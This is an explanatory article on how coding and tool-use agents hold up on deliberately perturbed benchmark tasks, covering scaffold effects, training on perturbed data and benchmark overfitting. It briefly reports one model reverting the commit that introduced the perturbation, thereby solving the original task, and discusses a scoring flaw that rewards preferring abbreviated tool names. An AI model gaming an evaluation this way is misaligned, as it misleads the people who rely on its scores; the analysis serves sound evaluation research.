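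The study tested Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, each in two scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and a single growing record of the work. OpenCode gives it 13 tools, including search and file editing, and lets it delegate jobs to helper agents. Each model and scaffold pair ran every unperturbed task 20 times and each of its 20 variants once, for 17,280 runs in all.

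The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in six combinations, while chance alone would produce about one.

| Drop in percentage points | Mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen on SWE-bench Verified | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| MiniMax on SWE-bench Verified | 2.7 | 0.5 |
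| Average of four models, SWE-bench Verified | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Average of four models, SWE-bench Pro | 1.9 | 3.7 |

On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen was the most robust of the four models in mini-SWE-agent and the least robust in OpenCode. MiniMax was more robust in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A tester who used only OpenCode would have called Qwen fragile, even though its score barely dropped in mini-SWE-agent. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and tasks.

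The reversal is more convincing for Qwen than for MiniMax, whose two drops differ by only 2.2 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The published intervals cover each combination separately, not the difference between scaffolds. Each combination also had its own random variants, which adds some noise to the comparison.

Mahmud and colleagues also call the simpler scaffold consistently more robust. The averages support this, but mini-SWE-agent's average on SWE-bench Pro comes almost entirely from Opus, and about two-thirds of Opus's loss comes from three tasks. The comparison covers only two scaffolds, which differ in many ways, so nobody can tell whether simplicity is the reason. Running OpenCode without its helper agents, and then without its search tools, would show which part matters.

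The study provides little support for calling particular tasks fragile. Of 432 comparisons for a single task and combination, 14 had an interval that excluded zero, and chance could produce up to about 22. On one task, MiniMax in OpenCode scored 55 points higher after the code became messier.

The perturbations also added work. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4.0% to 22.9% more across all eight combinations. This added difficulty may explain part of the drops in score, and a tighter spending limit would have made the drops larger.

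The runs show several ways to fail. Opus got lost among decoys when it searched for a keyword. Kimi blamed a failing test on a piece of split text, decided that it hadn't caused the failure itself, and submitted a wrong fix. MiniMax saw in the project's history that the latest change had introduced the strange code, and undid that change before making its final edits. An agent that does this is solving the original task, so its success is little evidence of robustness. In early trials, more decoys led agents to do this often, so Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys.

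A leaderboard would not show any of this. In three of the four pairings of scaffold and benchmark, the models ranked in the same order by success rate on the original and the rewritten code.

### Training on perturbed tasks

If an agent fails perturbed tasks, its developers can train it on them. Robotics researchers have long used a similar method called domain randomisation. They vary the friction, lighting or textures of a simulation so that the real world is more likely to resemble something the robot has practised on.

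Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to tool use alongside AgentRobustBench. They started from ToolRL, a public recipe that trains a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The model answers each training request four times, and the training favours answers with the right format, tool and arguments. They kept the recipe and its settings but replaced the roughly 4,000 clean examples with perturbed ones, spread evenly over 16 of their 22 perturbation types. They left out the six types in which a tool returns an error, because a fixed example can't include an error that occurs during a run.

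| Measure | Trained on clean tasks | Trained on perturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success on clean tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Success on all perturbed tasks | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Drop from typos and paraphrases | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Drop from added lookalike tools | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |
| Drop from misleading cost and speed information | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Drop from tool errors (not in the training data) | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

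Training on perturbed tasks did not lower the model's score on clean tasks. The model practised with lookalike tools and did not improve on them, but it did improve on tool errors, which it had never practised. Zhou and colleagues attribute this improvement to persistence. After an error, the model trained on clean tasks failed 380 times because it made no second call, compared with about 240 times for the model trained on perturbed tasks. The latter also made more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428, so some of its extra attempts failed.

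Persistence suits this benchmark's scoring rule, but in a real calendar it risks a duplicate booking. It may also be limited. When a timeout recurred on up to three attempts instead of one, the recovery rate of the model trained on clean tasks fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. Zhou and colleagues do not report this figure for the model trained on perturbed tasks.

They also ran a cleaner test of whether the benefit carries over to unfamiliar perturbations. They trained one new model on typos, paraphrases and lookalike tools, and another on the same amount of data with misleading cost and speed information included. They then tested both models on variants with misleading information.

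| Training data | Success on variants with misleading information |
|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 18.8% |
| Perturbed tasks without misleading information | 23.0% |
| Perturbed tasks with misleading information | 30.3% |

The gain without direct practice was 4.2 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.8), and direct practice added another 7.3. So just over a third of the total gain carried over from other perturbations. The interval covers variation between test cases but not between training runs, and each figure comes from a single trained model.

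### When the perturbations become the target

Once a set of perturbations is public, developers can fit their models to it, as they can with any benchmark. Scores on that set then rise without much improvement on perturbations outside it.

AgentRobustBench has a scoring flaw that can reward a habit with no value outside the benchmark. In one variant, a user asks for the capital of Brazil. The tool list still contains "country_info.capital", the right answer to the original task, but it also contains "cou_info.cap", which is now the only answer scored as correct. If the training data follow the same convention, a model can raise its score by learning to prefer abbreviated names. Some of the 7.3 points gained from direct practice may have come from this. Separate scores for variants with and without abbreviated names would show how many.

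One way to keep a model from passing by remembering individual variants is to generate new ones for every evaluation, as the program that Mahmud and colleagues wrote does. The model can still learn the 14 transformations. For example, it can learn to ignore any block under a condition that is never true.

Holding out a whole family of perturbations from training is a stronger safeguard. In the experiment above, a developer who trained on misleading information and reported only the result on that family would claim a gain of 11.5 points. The model trained without that family gained 4.2 points on it, which is a better guide to how it would handle a new kind of perturbation. Developers who train on perturbed tasks should therefore report both figures and state which families the training included.

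A held-out family works only while developers don't train on it. Keeping it private protects it for longer, but then outsiders can't find errors such as the one with the capital of Brazil. Writing new families avoids that problem but takes more effort, because each one needs its own validity checks. Evaluators may have to write new ones often. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from familiarity with the tasks.

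Fitting a model to known perturbations is sometimes right. Timeouts and rate limits are common in real use, and a company whose calendar often returns them should want an agent trained on those errors. The resulting score is good evidence of how the agent will handle that calendar, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a fault absent from its training.
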